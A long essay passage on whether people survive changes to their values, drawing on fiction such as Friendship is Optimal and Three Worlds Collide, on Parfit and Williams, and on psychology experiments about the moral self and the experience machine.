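In both of those cases, someone else's decision changes the world a person has to live in, but two other stories are about people who change themselves. *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997), by the Australian writer Greg Egan, follows a man who has hardly any values left to preserve. When Mark is 12, a brain tumour floods him with a chemical that signals happiness, and he stays cheerful even when he learns that the tumour may kill him. Treatment destroys the tumour but also the brain cells that respond to the chemical, and he spends the next 18 years unable to enjoy anything.

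At 30 he receives an artificial replacement for the missing cells. Its designer, Durrani, has combined brain records from 4,000 dead men, keeping every connection that any of them had, and she expects Mark's memories to pare the network down to his own tastes. Instead, he finds everyone beautiful and rates no piece of music below 18 out of 20. So Durrani's team gives him a set of imaginary sliders for adjusting what he enjoys. He drags one from 19 down to about 10 while listening to Beethoven, and the music no longer enthralls him.

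Mark can now decide what to want, and almost any choice would please him afterwards. The original Gandhi could ask what a pacifist would think of a sixth pill, but Mark has only what remains of his childhood self to guide him. From it he takes two rules, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone. These exclude some settings but leave millions of others, so he mostly does what is practical, such as making himself crave nothing less healthy than fruit.

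He falls in love almost as deliberately. He turns his interest in people down to 3 or 4, then turns it up while a stranger named Julia is browsing in the bookshop where he works. The higher the setting, the more he wants to raise it, but he keeps to a limit he fixed beforehand. This limit is a Schelling fence, though Egan's story came out 15 years before Alexander described the idea. It keeps his feelings within bounds, but it doesn't show whether he was right to choose those feelings, and he knows that all his choices may be wrong.

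The man in *The Gentle Romance* (2025), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, has many values at the start, and they change so gradually that he rarely has to choose between old and new ones. He is lonely and dislikes the thought of an AI watching him through his glasses, so he leaves the AI assistant switched off for months. When he finally tries it, it predicts that his distant future self will look back on him with love, and he laughs.

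Over the following decades he uses software that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, and a brain scanner that shows him fears he had hidden from himself. After weeks of doubt he gets an implant that can write memories into his mind, with safeguards that make him check every edit two or three times. He marries a woman called Elena. They upload their minds and later merge into a single mind, which eventually joins a hivemind.

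Each step suits someone who has taken the one before, but the lonely man at the beginning, like Gandhi, would probably have refused the last. Before joining the hivemind, the merged mind hesitates because part of it wants to be exceptional. It then decides that it only wanted to be exceptional in order to belong somewhere. This could be a real discovery, like the swimmer's realization that she was trying to impress her father. But a mind that had already partly stopped caring about being exceptional would find the same explanation convincing.

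The man is better off than Gandhi in other ways. Nobody pays him to become worse, and most of the changes relieve a loneliness that he already wanted to escape. He also gets to leave the hivemind when it can't agree whether to colonize the stars and splits up so that each member can decide alone. He finds solitude strange, makes his choice at once, and looks back with love on the cynical young man he used to be. But he still remembers decades of companionship, so the split can show only that the later man is content, not whether the earlier man would have agreed, even if they are the same person.

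Mark knows that he is choosing his values, while Ngo's character mostly believes that he is finding out what he wanted all along. This makes Ngo's character more like Callard's music student, and his life is certainly happier than Mark's. But he is also more vulnerable to a gradual mistake, since he sees no need to limit how his values change.

### Trusting other people's values

Taken to their limits, the instrumental argument and *Value is Fragile* would together make it hard to trust anybody. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as trusting neither nature nor intelligence to produce anything good. Nature is indifferent enough to produce wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, and the Babyeaters are a fictional example of the same indifference. Intelligence only helps a creature get what it already wants. Yudkowsky does trust human hearts, because evolution happened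 to give them the values by which he judges everything else.

Carlsmith then asks why he should trust other people's hearts. The usual argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree about nearly every ordinary choice but disagree completely about the best possible universe. For example, almost everyone approves of giving to charity and disapproves of robbing the poor. But a very powerful optimizer would search far beyond such choices, and might find a future that is perfect by one set of values and worthless by the other.

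That reasoning applies to humans as much as to aliens or machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with one ideal experience repeated forever, or with a life of simulated achievements. If they still felt this way on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future as thoroughly as an AI whose only goal was paperclips. A person would also have reason to distrust their own later self, because a book or a love affair might slightly change their values. They could safely give control of the universe only to themselves as they are at this exact moment.

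Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. The conclusion depends on somebody taking control of everything and optimizing as hard as possible. People have never shared a utility function, and they live together partly because none of them has that much power. Carlsmith therefore thinks the danger is largely about the balance of power. He adds that a balance among many powerful beings would not help humans much if none of them cared about human welfare.

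The instrumental argument is weaker for people who control little of the world, because small changes in their values matter less to the world. Little changes for anyone else when Lars comes to enjoy being a pony, but Hanna's decision to put ponies into CelestAI's goal had consequences that reached other galaxies.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith considers whether respecting people's boundaries might matter more than having the right values. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who mainly want to make paperclips with their own money. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but a liberal society would allow it, just as it allows stamp collecting. He then supposes that the sect honestly earns most of the world's wealth and will turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips, while everyone else keeps an ample share. He would consider that a catastrophic waste,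 but not in the same class as killing people and taking their property, and he would not think it justified the same violence in response.

He observes that Yudkowsky made the Babyeaters torture children, when he could have written about aliens who merely waste their resources. Most people accept that outsiders may cross a boundary to stop someone inside it from being killed. By this standard, the Superhappies have a strong case for rescuing the Babyeaters' children. They have a weaker case for helping a ten-year-old with a broken finger, whose pain human doctors only partly numb. They have hardly any case for changing an adult who would rather keep the capacity for pain.

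By the same standard, the Confessor's generation had a stronger case than he recognizes. If his descendants had merely taken up music he hated, he would not have been justified in overthrowing them. But if some people still minded what the new law allowed others to do to them, it removed one of their most basic protections, and the survivors had a serious reason to resist.

Carlsmith admits that respect for boundaries is not a neutral outlook and that the boundaries are often hard to draw. The Superhappies share their thoughts during sex and may not see why anyone would want a boundary between minds. Akon's contemporaries have moved a boundary that the Confessor's generation nearly rebelled to defend. A society that respects boundaries can safely let many of its other values drift, but it has to keep that respect, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the first pill.

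## Whether the person survives the change

The arguments for and against changing one's values mostly rest on the assumption that the same person exists before and after the change. CelestAI made Lars enjoy life as a pony, which did him a favour only if that pony is still Lars. If the change ended Lars and replaced him with a more contented pony, he gained nothing, and agreeing to it was more like agreeing to die.

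When people emigrate to Equestria, their minds move from a brain to a computer, their bodies turn from human to pony, and some of their desires and memories change. These changes could happen separately. CelestAI's servers could presumably run someone in a simulated human body without changing any of their desires. The Superhappies would leave people with living brains in human bodies and would mainly change what they feel.

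The phrase "the same person" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what philosophers call qualitative identity, which means being alike, or numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Identical twins may be alike in nearly every way, but they are two people. A woman of eighty and the baby she once was are one person, though they are very unlike each other. Whether someone survives an operation is a question about numerical identity.

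### Bodies, minds and degrees

On bodily theories, a person lasts as long as their living body does, or enough of their brain. Psychological theories go back to John Locke, who tied identity to memory. Derek Parfit gave a more exact version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people at different times are psychologically connected if direct links hold between them, such as when the later one remembers what the earlier one did, still has the same desire, or carries out the earlier one's intention. The connection is strong if, from one day to the next, at least half as many links hold as in nearly everyone's ordinary life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was six, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being six.

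Parfit thought people care about identity mainly because it usually comes with these links. He held that the links are what matter, and that they come in degrees, so someone can have more or less of what matters in survival.

| Change | Bodily theories | Psychological continuity | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| From brain to computer | The person dies when the scan destroys the brain | The person survives, if there is only one copy | About as good as ordinary survival, however many copies there are |
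| From human to pony body | The person survives if the living brain does | The person survives | Little is lost, except links that depend on the old body |
| From old to new desires and memories | The person survives | The person survives if enough links hold at each step | The more links the change breaks, the more is lost |

Someone who holds a bodily theory of personal identity should fear uploading but expect to survive almost any change to their desires. On Parfit's view, a faithful upload is safer than a thorough change of desires.

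### From brain to computer

In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), Paul Durham wakes in a sunny bedroom and realizes that he is a Copy, an upload made from a scan of Durham's brain. The original Durham is still living in his flat, spending his money and sleeping with his girlfriend. Four earlier Copies shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking. This one tries to do the same and finds that the original has disabled the option.

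The Copy remembers volunteering. He also remembers that, while preparing for life in a simulation, he took secret comfort in knowing that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear.

Both the Copy and the man in the flat are psychologically continuous with Durham as he was before the scan. They can't both be numerically identical to him, because they would then be identical to each other, and one is trapped while the other is free. Defenders of the psychological theory usually answer that a person survives only if just one later person is psychologically continuous with them. Under that rule, the Copy would have been Durham if the scan had killed the original.

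Parfit found this hard to believe, since the Copy's mind and history would be the same in both cases. He concluded that the links matter whether or not there is a rival. By destroying the brain, CelestAI removes the rival and makes it easier to say that the emigrant survives. But this doesn't strengthen the pony's links to the human who signed up, and it also takes away the comfort Durham had of remaining outside.

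In Egan's novel, 98 percent of Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 percent of those Copies choose to stop running soon after waking. Every Copy of a young and healthy person has done so. The emigrants may be calmer partly because CelestAI gives them a world designed to suit them, while Durham's Copy gets a bedroom and a recorded view of Sydney.

### From human to pony

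The change of body matters less to survival than its prominence in the story suggests. On a bodily theory, emigrants die when they lose their brains, and they would have died even if they had woken up in a simulated human body. On a psychological theory, they survive losing their hands as an amputee does, though they lose a little more if, like a pianist, they had skills and pleasures that depended on having hands.

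Ordinary people seem to agree. In one of the five experiments in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 318 Americans imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each of his traits would come too. Moral traits averaged 4.73 and bodily traits 2.19, with fingerprints lowest of all. The ranking was the same among people who didn't believe in souls.

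### Williams's two tellings and Parfit's spectrum

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the strongest case that people survive having their desires and memories replaced. "The Self and the Future" (1970) tells one story in two ways. In the first, a machine will swap the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Afterwards, one body will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. If A has to choose selfishly beforehand, he will probably want the money to go to B's body, since it will have his memories and character. This suggests that A himself would move to B's body.

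In the second telling, a man says he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first erase your memories, which is no comfort, because people can be in agony without remembering who they are. Then he says he will also change your character and give you false memories. He will take these from another living person, and finally he will give that person yours. None of these additions seems a reason to stop being afraid, and the last affects only somebody else. But this is what happens to A's body in the first telling.

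On the second telling, a person survives being rewritten. Lars could have said on his first day in Equestria, "I am going to like this," and been right. When Akon pinches his arm for the last time in the Normal Ending, he assumes that he will still exist afterward, no longer able to feel it. If so, the crew members who kill themselves over the Superhappies' terms choose certain death over a change they would have survived. Some might still prefer death, but they can't justify it by saying that the change would have killed them anyway.

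The second telling has the advantage of saying "you" throughout, which assumes that the victim survives each step. Parfit tested Williams's reasoning by imagining a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories and traits with Napoleon's. No single switch seems to end Parfit's life, so Williams's reasoning implies that the man who exists after the last switch, with Napoleon's mind and none of Parfit's, is still Parfit.

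Parfit then supposed that each switch also replaced some of his cells, until after the last one nothing of him was left and the surgeon had built a copy of Greta Garbo at thirty. He would clearly survive the first switch, and the copy of Garbo would clearly not be him. But if each of a hundred switches left him the same person, he would still be the same person after all hundred. Either one particular switch kills him, though nobody could find out which, or the question "Is it still me?" has no answer partway through the series. Parfit thought it has no answer there, and that someone who knew how many of his cells and memories remained would know everything there was to know.

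On this view, a person can discount a future in which her values have been rewritten. The life of the woman who wants to swim the Channel would score 60 if a helper trained her, and 95 by her new values if it replaced her ambition with an easy one. Setting aside the doubts about comparing the two scores, if she cares about her future in proportion to its links with her present self, and the operation left a share c of those links, the new life would be worth 95c to her. Accepting would then be in her interest only if c were above about 0.63. Changing one ambition would probably preserve enough links, but remaking her character so that she never missed the sea might not. Williams would presumably tell her to count the full 95, because she will still exist to enjoy the new life.

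The choice between the two views also affects how to protect people. One safeguard against a bad alteration would be to restore everyone automatically after a trial month. This only undoes the change if the altered person is still the same person, but if the alteration was thorough enough to produce someone new, it kills that new person, who never agreed to it.

### Peer, and lives without end

Peer, another character in *Permutation City*, is a Copy who "persistently rewrites who he is", as the magazine Reactor puts it, by replacing his passions at intervals. Suppose he loves woodwork for a few years and then insects. If his passions make up 30 percent of his psychological links, and he keeps his memories and everything else, any two versions of him share about 70 percent of those links. That is enough for strong connection, so he survives every change on the psychological theory, as he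 does on Williams's view.

Parfit also counts carrying out an earlier self's intention as a connection between selves. Peer has this connection, because Peer the insect-lover exists because Peer the woodworker meant to become somebody like him. It would be missing if the Superhappies had imposed the same passion on him. A person who chooses to be rewritten therefore keeps slightly more of what matters than one who is forced to be, even if their brains end up the same. The difference is small, though, and Lars's reluctant request for new tastes is hardly a plan for his life.

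Síofra, the heroine of *Caelum Est Conterrens* (roughly, "Heaven Is Terrifying"), faces a much longer series of changes. She is a middle-aged woman who adores Equestria Online and has to decide whether to emigrate. Chatoyance introduces the story by asking whether Síofra can hope to understand what she would be choosing, or trust the AI offering it. Even if she trusts CelestAI completely, she has to ask how much of an endless life would be hers.

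An immortal mind could keep growing, or it could return now and then to an earlier state. Suppose a growing mind loses 3 percent of its remaining links to Síofra each year. About half would be left after 23 years and practically none after a thousand, although the chain from each day to the next would never break. On the psychological theory she lives forever. But if she weights each year by its links to her now, the whole of eternity adds up to

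1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + ... = 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33

fully connected years, which is about as much as she might expect from staying on Earth.

If CelestAI instead restored her every thousand years to the mind she had on arrival, each cycle would add another 33, and the total would grow without limit. By this measure, Síofra should prefer to keep going back. The pony at the end of each cycle would disagree, because she would lose a thousand years of memories and friendships and have little in common with the woman who took her place. A mind that keeps growing loses what it was at the start so gradually that nobody suffers the loss at any particular moment, which may be why growth seems the more natural way to live forever.

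### Experiments on the moral self

Parfit's links don't all seem equally important. Ceasing to care whether other people suffer seems to matter more than forgetting how to ride a bicycle, though each breaks one link. The classic real case is Phineas Gage, an American railway worker who had an iron rod driven through his head by an explosion in 1848. According to Shoemaker and Tobia, in *Personal Identity*, he was sitting up and talking when the doctor arrived half an hour later. He kept his memory and speech but reportedly became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage".

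Strohminger and Nichols tested whether moral changes affect judgments of identity more than other mental changes do. They had 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant whose doctors replace damaged parts of his brain after a car crash. Each person read one version of the outcome and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 if Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

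In another of their experiments, 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. On average, they rated the change at 61 percent for moral traits, 52 for personality traits, 40 for desires and 39 for memories. Several of the individual traits resemble ones changed in the stories.

| What the pill removes | Average rating of how much the person changes |
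|---|---|
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| The ability to feel pain | 58% |
| Cherished memories of time spent with parents | 53% |
| Wanting to be a doctor | 36% |
| Enjoyment of a favourite food | 28% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20% |

By these ratings, Lars's new taste for pony life is a fairly minor change. The Superhappies' offer is more serious because pain scored far above the other senses and slightly above virtuousness, which came to 57 percent. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people link the capacity for pain with having any moral status. The Superhappies' plan to remove their own sympathetic pain in a hopeless case might do less damage, since they would keep the urge to help.

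Imagined pills are weak evidence about real people, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends, mostly spouses, of patients with brain disease. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases had disrupted daily life about equally.

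Across all the patients, a change in moral traits strongly predicted a loss of perceived identity, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15, and loss of memory had no measurable effect. Within the Alzheimer's group, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, which was not statistically significant, though a larger sample might show a real effect. The same respondents rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a hurt spouse may have rated both lower.

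Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the basic result of the 2014 study. Researchers agree less about its cause. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, a paper in Psychological Science, proposes that a trait matters to identity when people believe that many of a person's other traits depend on it. On that account, replacing the swimmer's ambition could change her a great deal if she had built her friendships and habits around it, although ambitions in general score low.

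If moral change matters most to identity, rewriting someone's values threatens it more than uploading does. The experiments didn't test uploading, but in a similar case, doctors replaced part of Jim's brain and his mind stayed the same, and people mostly agreed that he was still Jim. People should therefore judge an emigrant who arrives in Equestria with an intact conscience to be the same person. CelestAI would damage identity more by making a kind man cruel without uploading him.

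### Whether people are judging identity or approving of the change

Every moral change in Jim's story was for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, also tested a change for the better. Some of the 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and others read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then rated whom they agreed with on a scale from 1 (a character who thought Phineas had survived) to 7 (a character who thought a different person had taken his place). The average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he got better, though the two changes were equally large.

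Tobia found the same pattern with a case of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to him and wants her to treat a husband without them as somebody else. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Another 140 people read either this story or a version in which the young man wants to keep the land and the older one wants to give it away. Their answers averaged 3.63 when the Russian lost his generous ideals and 2.85 when he gained them.

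This suggests that people partly judge whether they like the change. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) had similarly found that people think moral improvements reveal a person's true self more than declines do. Lee and Feldman replicated this in 2025, with an effect about half as large. But approval can't explain everything, because moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does, according to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of one team's research. People who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy gave morality less extra weight, or none.

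Starmans and Bloom (2018) raise a more basic objection to the whole field in *Nothing Personal*. Someone who says that Jim is no longer the same person may only mean that he is very different. People say this of a friend who comes back changed from a year abroad, without concluding that he no longer owes his debts. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that the simplest reading of the evidence is that people do think moral goodness defines a person, and therefore that removing it ends that person's existence.

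In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's Phineas experiment and then asked how many people the story described, apart from the doctors and the two characters who disagree. The direction of the change affected the usual ratings as before. But about 92 percent of participants counted one person, whether Phineas got better or worse. In Jim's story, 93 percent counted one person when he had no conscience, 91 percent when he had no memories and 86 percent when he was unchanged. Loss of conscience still lowered agreement that he was "still Jim" more than loss of memory did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

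Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) give the best reply so far in *The moral self and moral duties*. They reasoned that people who think a loved one has gone should also feel released from their duties to that person. They gave 290 people a story in which a mad scientist swaps the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and asked which patient, if either, was the loved one. Eighteen percent said neither when the patients had no mental change, 32 percent when both had lost their memories, and 40 percent when both had lost their consciences. Participants then chose which patient would get a single dose of medicine. They were more likely to save neither when the patients had lost their consciences than when they had lost their memories.

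That is some evidence that people aren't just speaking loosely. But these patients also felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture the people they used to love, so someone might let such a patient die because he was frightening, while still knowing who he was. Counting people is a more direct test of numerical identity, and on that test nearly everyone thinks a person survives even the loss of a conscience, which is close to Williams's answer.

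The ratings are still evidence of what friends and families lose. In the dementia study, relationships suffered most when the patient no longer seemed to be the same person, and this perceived change in identity accounted for nearly all the harm that moral change did to relationships. A wife whose husband came back from CelestAI without his kindness would have a real loss to mourn, even if he was still the same person and legally her husband.

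But the ratings can't settle a dispute between species, because each would approve of different changes. The Superhappies see a human without pain as the same person with a defect removed, while the Pilot thinks the change makes people inhuman. The crew planned to raise Babyeater children who would never want to eat their young. Most human readers would see them as the same children, improved, but a Babyeater parent would see them as corrupted, as the young Russian sees his later self.

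## What readers' discomfort is evidence of

Human readers disagree about these changes almost as much as the species in the stories do. Nobody seems to have polled the readers of either main story, so most of the evidence about their reactions comes from comments. The chapter of *Three Worlds Collide* in which the crew destroys Huygens has 91 comments on LessWrong, including several by Yudkowsky and by readers who commented more than once. People who read a blog about cognitive biases and care enough about a story to argue over it are not a random sample of humanity, so their comments show which reactions people can have but not how common each one is.

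### What readers said they would do

One reader of that chapter would rather have accepted the Superhappies' deal. Another thought humans would fight even without hope, because humans have seldom surrendered to conquerors who meant to destroy them. A third would have blown up the star at the meeting place and abandoned the Babyeater children. This reader also admitted to buying ice cream with money that could have helped starving children. A fourth wanted an alliance with the Babyeaters against the Superhappies, because humans and Babyeaters both have ideas of honour and justified suffering.

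A reader can dislike the offer without being willing to kill to escape it. One reader would have refused the changes even as a gift, but couldn't see how avoiding them was worth fifteen billion lives. A poll only about whether to destroy Huygens would group this reader with people who wanted the changes.

The True Ending disturbed people too. One reader agreed with it and stopped thinking about it, then about six months later woke up screaming with the thought "It's WRONG to be right!" Someone in the same discussion tried to comfort anyone still upset by declaring that the victims hadn't really died. The commenter reasoned that a sensible civilization would have sent a flotilla instead of one ship, and would never have settled fifteen billion people in a frontier system.

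Readers who call *Friendship is Optimal* a utopia may mean only that its world is better than ours. One LessWrong member would choose CelestAI's world over the present one because it preserves much of what people value and leaves most of them satisfied. *MLP* describes a similar reaction as typical, that Equestria would be hell but still better than our world. These two readers may disagree about very little. Both compare Equestria with the world as it is, but the second also compares it with the world as it should be. The LessWrong member suggested dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia" for this reason.

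### Five explanations and how to test them

Readers may be uncomfortable because they have noticed that people would lose something important. But the discomfort could have other causes, and if one of those is responsible, some change to the story should make the discomfort go away.

| Possible cause | Change that should remove the discomfort | Closest existing version |
|---|---|---|
| People would lose something worth having | The aliens remove pain and damage nothing else | A reader who would accept on exactly that condition |
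| The change is unfamiliar | Humans have never felt pain, and aliens offer to add it | The Superhappies, who have long lived without pain |
| The details are repellent or silly | Nobody has to eat infants or become a pony | A reader's plan for the Superhappies to act as go-betweens, so that humans and Babyeaters need not adopt each other's customs |
| Readers don't trust whoever makes the offer | Humans alter themselves | Pearce's plan to abolish suffering |
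| Somebody else makes the choice | Each person can accept or refuse | A reader's proposal to switch pain off by default and let anyone turn it on |

The comments give some support to most of these explanations. One reader at first saw the Superhappies' offer as simply good, but later decided that the aliens lacked something important and that humans should have bargained to keep more. This reader seems to have noticed a real loss. Another said the result bothered them less than the change being sudden and coming from outside. That reader might have been content with a slow change that humans had chosen, but the reader who would refuse the changes even as a gift would not.

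Some people who love ponies still find these stories unsettling, so the silliness of ponies can't explain their unease. Some readers of Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* were delighted by its first chapters, and one said that the story satisfied their values through friendship and ponies. Others found the same chapters creepy. One wrote, "I'm frightened... and yet I have no idea why." According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, Iceman's original story is full of "fridge horror", the wiki's name for horror that readers notice only when they think about a story afterwards. Readers would feel disgust at ponies straight away, but it takes some thought to wonder what happened to inhabited planets that CelestAI used for raw material.

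Distrust of CelestAI explains more of readers' discomfort. One of Chatoyance's readers was disturbed that CelestAI pronounced the heroine's name correctly the first time. Another replied that games are supposed to do that and asked whether the unease was left over from Iceman's story, and the first reader thought it probably was. In most games, correct pronunciation would be a pleasant surprise, but it seems sinister when the player knows what CelestAI can do.

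Some readers of *Three Worlds Collide* distrusted the Superhappies so much that they were no longer judging the offer Yudkowsky had described. One suggested that the aliens had invented the Babyeaters to make humans easier to manipulate. Another thought the aliens couldn't reform a species in a few weeks but could kill most of it in that time. A third replied that aliens who were lying could have destroyed the human ship and attacked instead.

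Letting people switch pain on would satisfy readers who object only to losing the choice. It wouldn't satisfy readers who think pain makes life richer, because people who had never felt pain would rarely switch it on. It also wouldn't reassure readers who distrust the aliens who install the switch.

A proper experiment would give each reader either the original story or a version with one of the five changes, and ask whether they would accept the offer. Suppose half would accept in the original and a change raised that to 65 percent. With about 170 readers per version, or about 1,000 in total, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The experiment could still miss a cause, because a reader who both distrusts the aliens and hates the thought of eating infants might refuse any version that changed only one of these things.

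### The reversal test

The second explanation, unfamiliarity, is a form of status quo bias, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state. The paper describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap it for the other. The researchers assigned the gifts at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but roughly 90 percent kept what they had.

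Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this bias in moral judgements. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something and also bad to reduce it, they need to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. It would be a coincidence for the best amount to be the one that already exists, so if they can't explain it, status quo bias is a likely cause of their judgement. Bostrom and Ord used the test to defend raising human intelligence, which many people oppose although they wouldn't want to lower it.

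The same steps work for pain:

1. Someone objects to making humans feel less pain.
2. Asked whether humans should feel more, they say no.
3. They must therefore think that the present amount is better than any amount close to it.
4. If they can't say why, they may be defending it only because people are used to it.

The present amount of pain is probably too high. Evolution favours reproduction, which isn't the same as a good life, and conditions have changed. For example, pain from a tumour is no use as a warning to a patient whose doctors already know about it. These reasons count against the objection that evolution has already found the best amount of pain, though Bostrom and Ord accept that kind of argument for the size of the human heart.

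This doesn't show that the best amount is zero. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Suppose human pain is now at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and life would be best at 2. Someone who rejects both 5 and 7 is making a mistake, since 5 would be an improvement. But 0 could still be worse than 6. The test therefore supports the Superhappies' plan less well than it supports what Yudkowsky called the path of courage, which would remove only the worst pain.

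Another test for the bias is to imagine starting without pain. Hardly anyone would think it kind to give pain to the Superhappies, which seems odd if pain is too valuable to take away from humans. But the Superhappies are used to their lives too, so readers who would leave them alone may be showing the same bias. One commenter in another discussion suspected that a species without love or humour would see little value in either if someone invented it. The Superhappies do agree to learn humour, but only as part of a bargain.

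Transition costs are a better reason for treating the two species differently. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, where few people doubt that the metric system is better, but switching might cost more than it was worth. Humans could similarly be right to keep pain and the Superhappies right to stay without it, because either change would be very disruptive. Bostrom and Ord think people often exaggerate transition costs, which come only once, while the benefits continue. In the Normal Ending, these costs include all the suicides that result from the change, even if the people who killed themselves were biased. The Superhappies could have reduced the harm by starting with volunteers.

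Bostrom and Ord designed a second test that sets these drawbacks aside. They imagine that a poison in the water causes mild brain damage, and that everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that makes up for it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they have ever been. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

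Suppose a disease makes every injury hurt twice as much, and a permanent treatment halves the pain to compensate. When the disease dies out, injuries will hurt half as much as they do today. Hardly anyone would spread the disease again to restore today's level of pain. People might want to keep the disease if they would feel no pain without it, because they would no longer notice burns.

Attachment is another possible reply. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them wasn't irrational. Similarly, people can love human life, including its pain, without believing they would have designed it this way. Parents can judge talent correctly and still refuse to exchange their daughter for a more talented child. Attachment also explains why someone might want to keep human pain but not give it to the Superhappies, who aren't attached to it.

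Bostrom and Ord answer that someone judging what is best for everybody has to do more than report their own preferences. Other people's attachments still count, they add, but a biased judge may overestimate how strong they are. Newborn children are not yet attached to pain, so this reply supports the Pilot's case more than that of the parents whom the Lady 3rd criticizes.

One reader of *Three Worlds Collide* thought that the wish to stay human was at least partly status quo bias, since a person of 25 is already very different from the child they were at five. Another doubted that anyone would ever draw a clear line between biases, which Yudkowsky wants people to overcome, and values, which he wants them to keep. The reversal test doesn't draw that line either. Under the test, people's failure to give a reason counts as evidence of bias, but they may also fail because they value something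 that they can't explain in terms of anything else. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to satisfy the test, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have looked for status quo bias in reactions to a similar offer. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone inside it would believe they were writing a great poem or falling in love, and would forget that a machine was producing the experience. In his 1989 version, the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took this as proof that a good life requires more than pleasant experiences.

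In a study by Weijers (2014), 84 percent of students said they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. But 34 percent of those who refused had ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. If we discard their answers and keep everyone who accepted, about 78 percent of the rest still refused, so a failure to imagine the machine properly can't account for most of the result.

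De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students whether they would leave an experience machine rather than whether they would enter one. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to your door, apologizes because a mix-up has left you connected to such a machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each version to 24 students. Only three wanted to leave if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with thirteen if they knew nothing about their real life and twelve if they were really a rich artist.

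De Brigard concluded that people prefer whichever life they already have, so their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value reality. Reports of his experiment often give only the result for the version in which leaving the machine meant prison, where 13 percent chose reality. That result is weak evidence of bias, because anyone might stay in a machine to avoid prison. In the other two versions, about half were willing to leave everyone they knew for a reality they had never seen, whereas nearly all should have stayed if they cared only about keeping their present life. With 24 students in each group, the true proportion willing to leave could easily be 40 or 65 percent, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends his explanation and adds that aversion to risk may also affect the choice.

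Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half their life in the machine and had most of their best experiences there. This time 55 percent chose the machine. The result suggests that familiarity explains part of the usual refusal, although people may also be more willing to choose a life for a stranger that they would consider beneath themselves.

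Two other studies changed the offer. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of people would enter the machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that made them feel just as good without changing how they perceived the world. Rowland (2017) asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, one real and one inside a machine, and more than 90 percent chose the real one. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, so many may have chosen the real one just to break a tie.

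In Löhr (2018), philosophers did no better than other people at imagining Nozick's experience machine as he described it. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 percent had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 percent of other people. Some said they couldn't abandon a husband or a son, although Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too.

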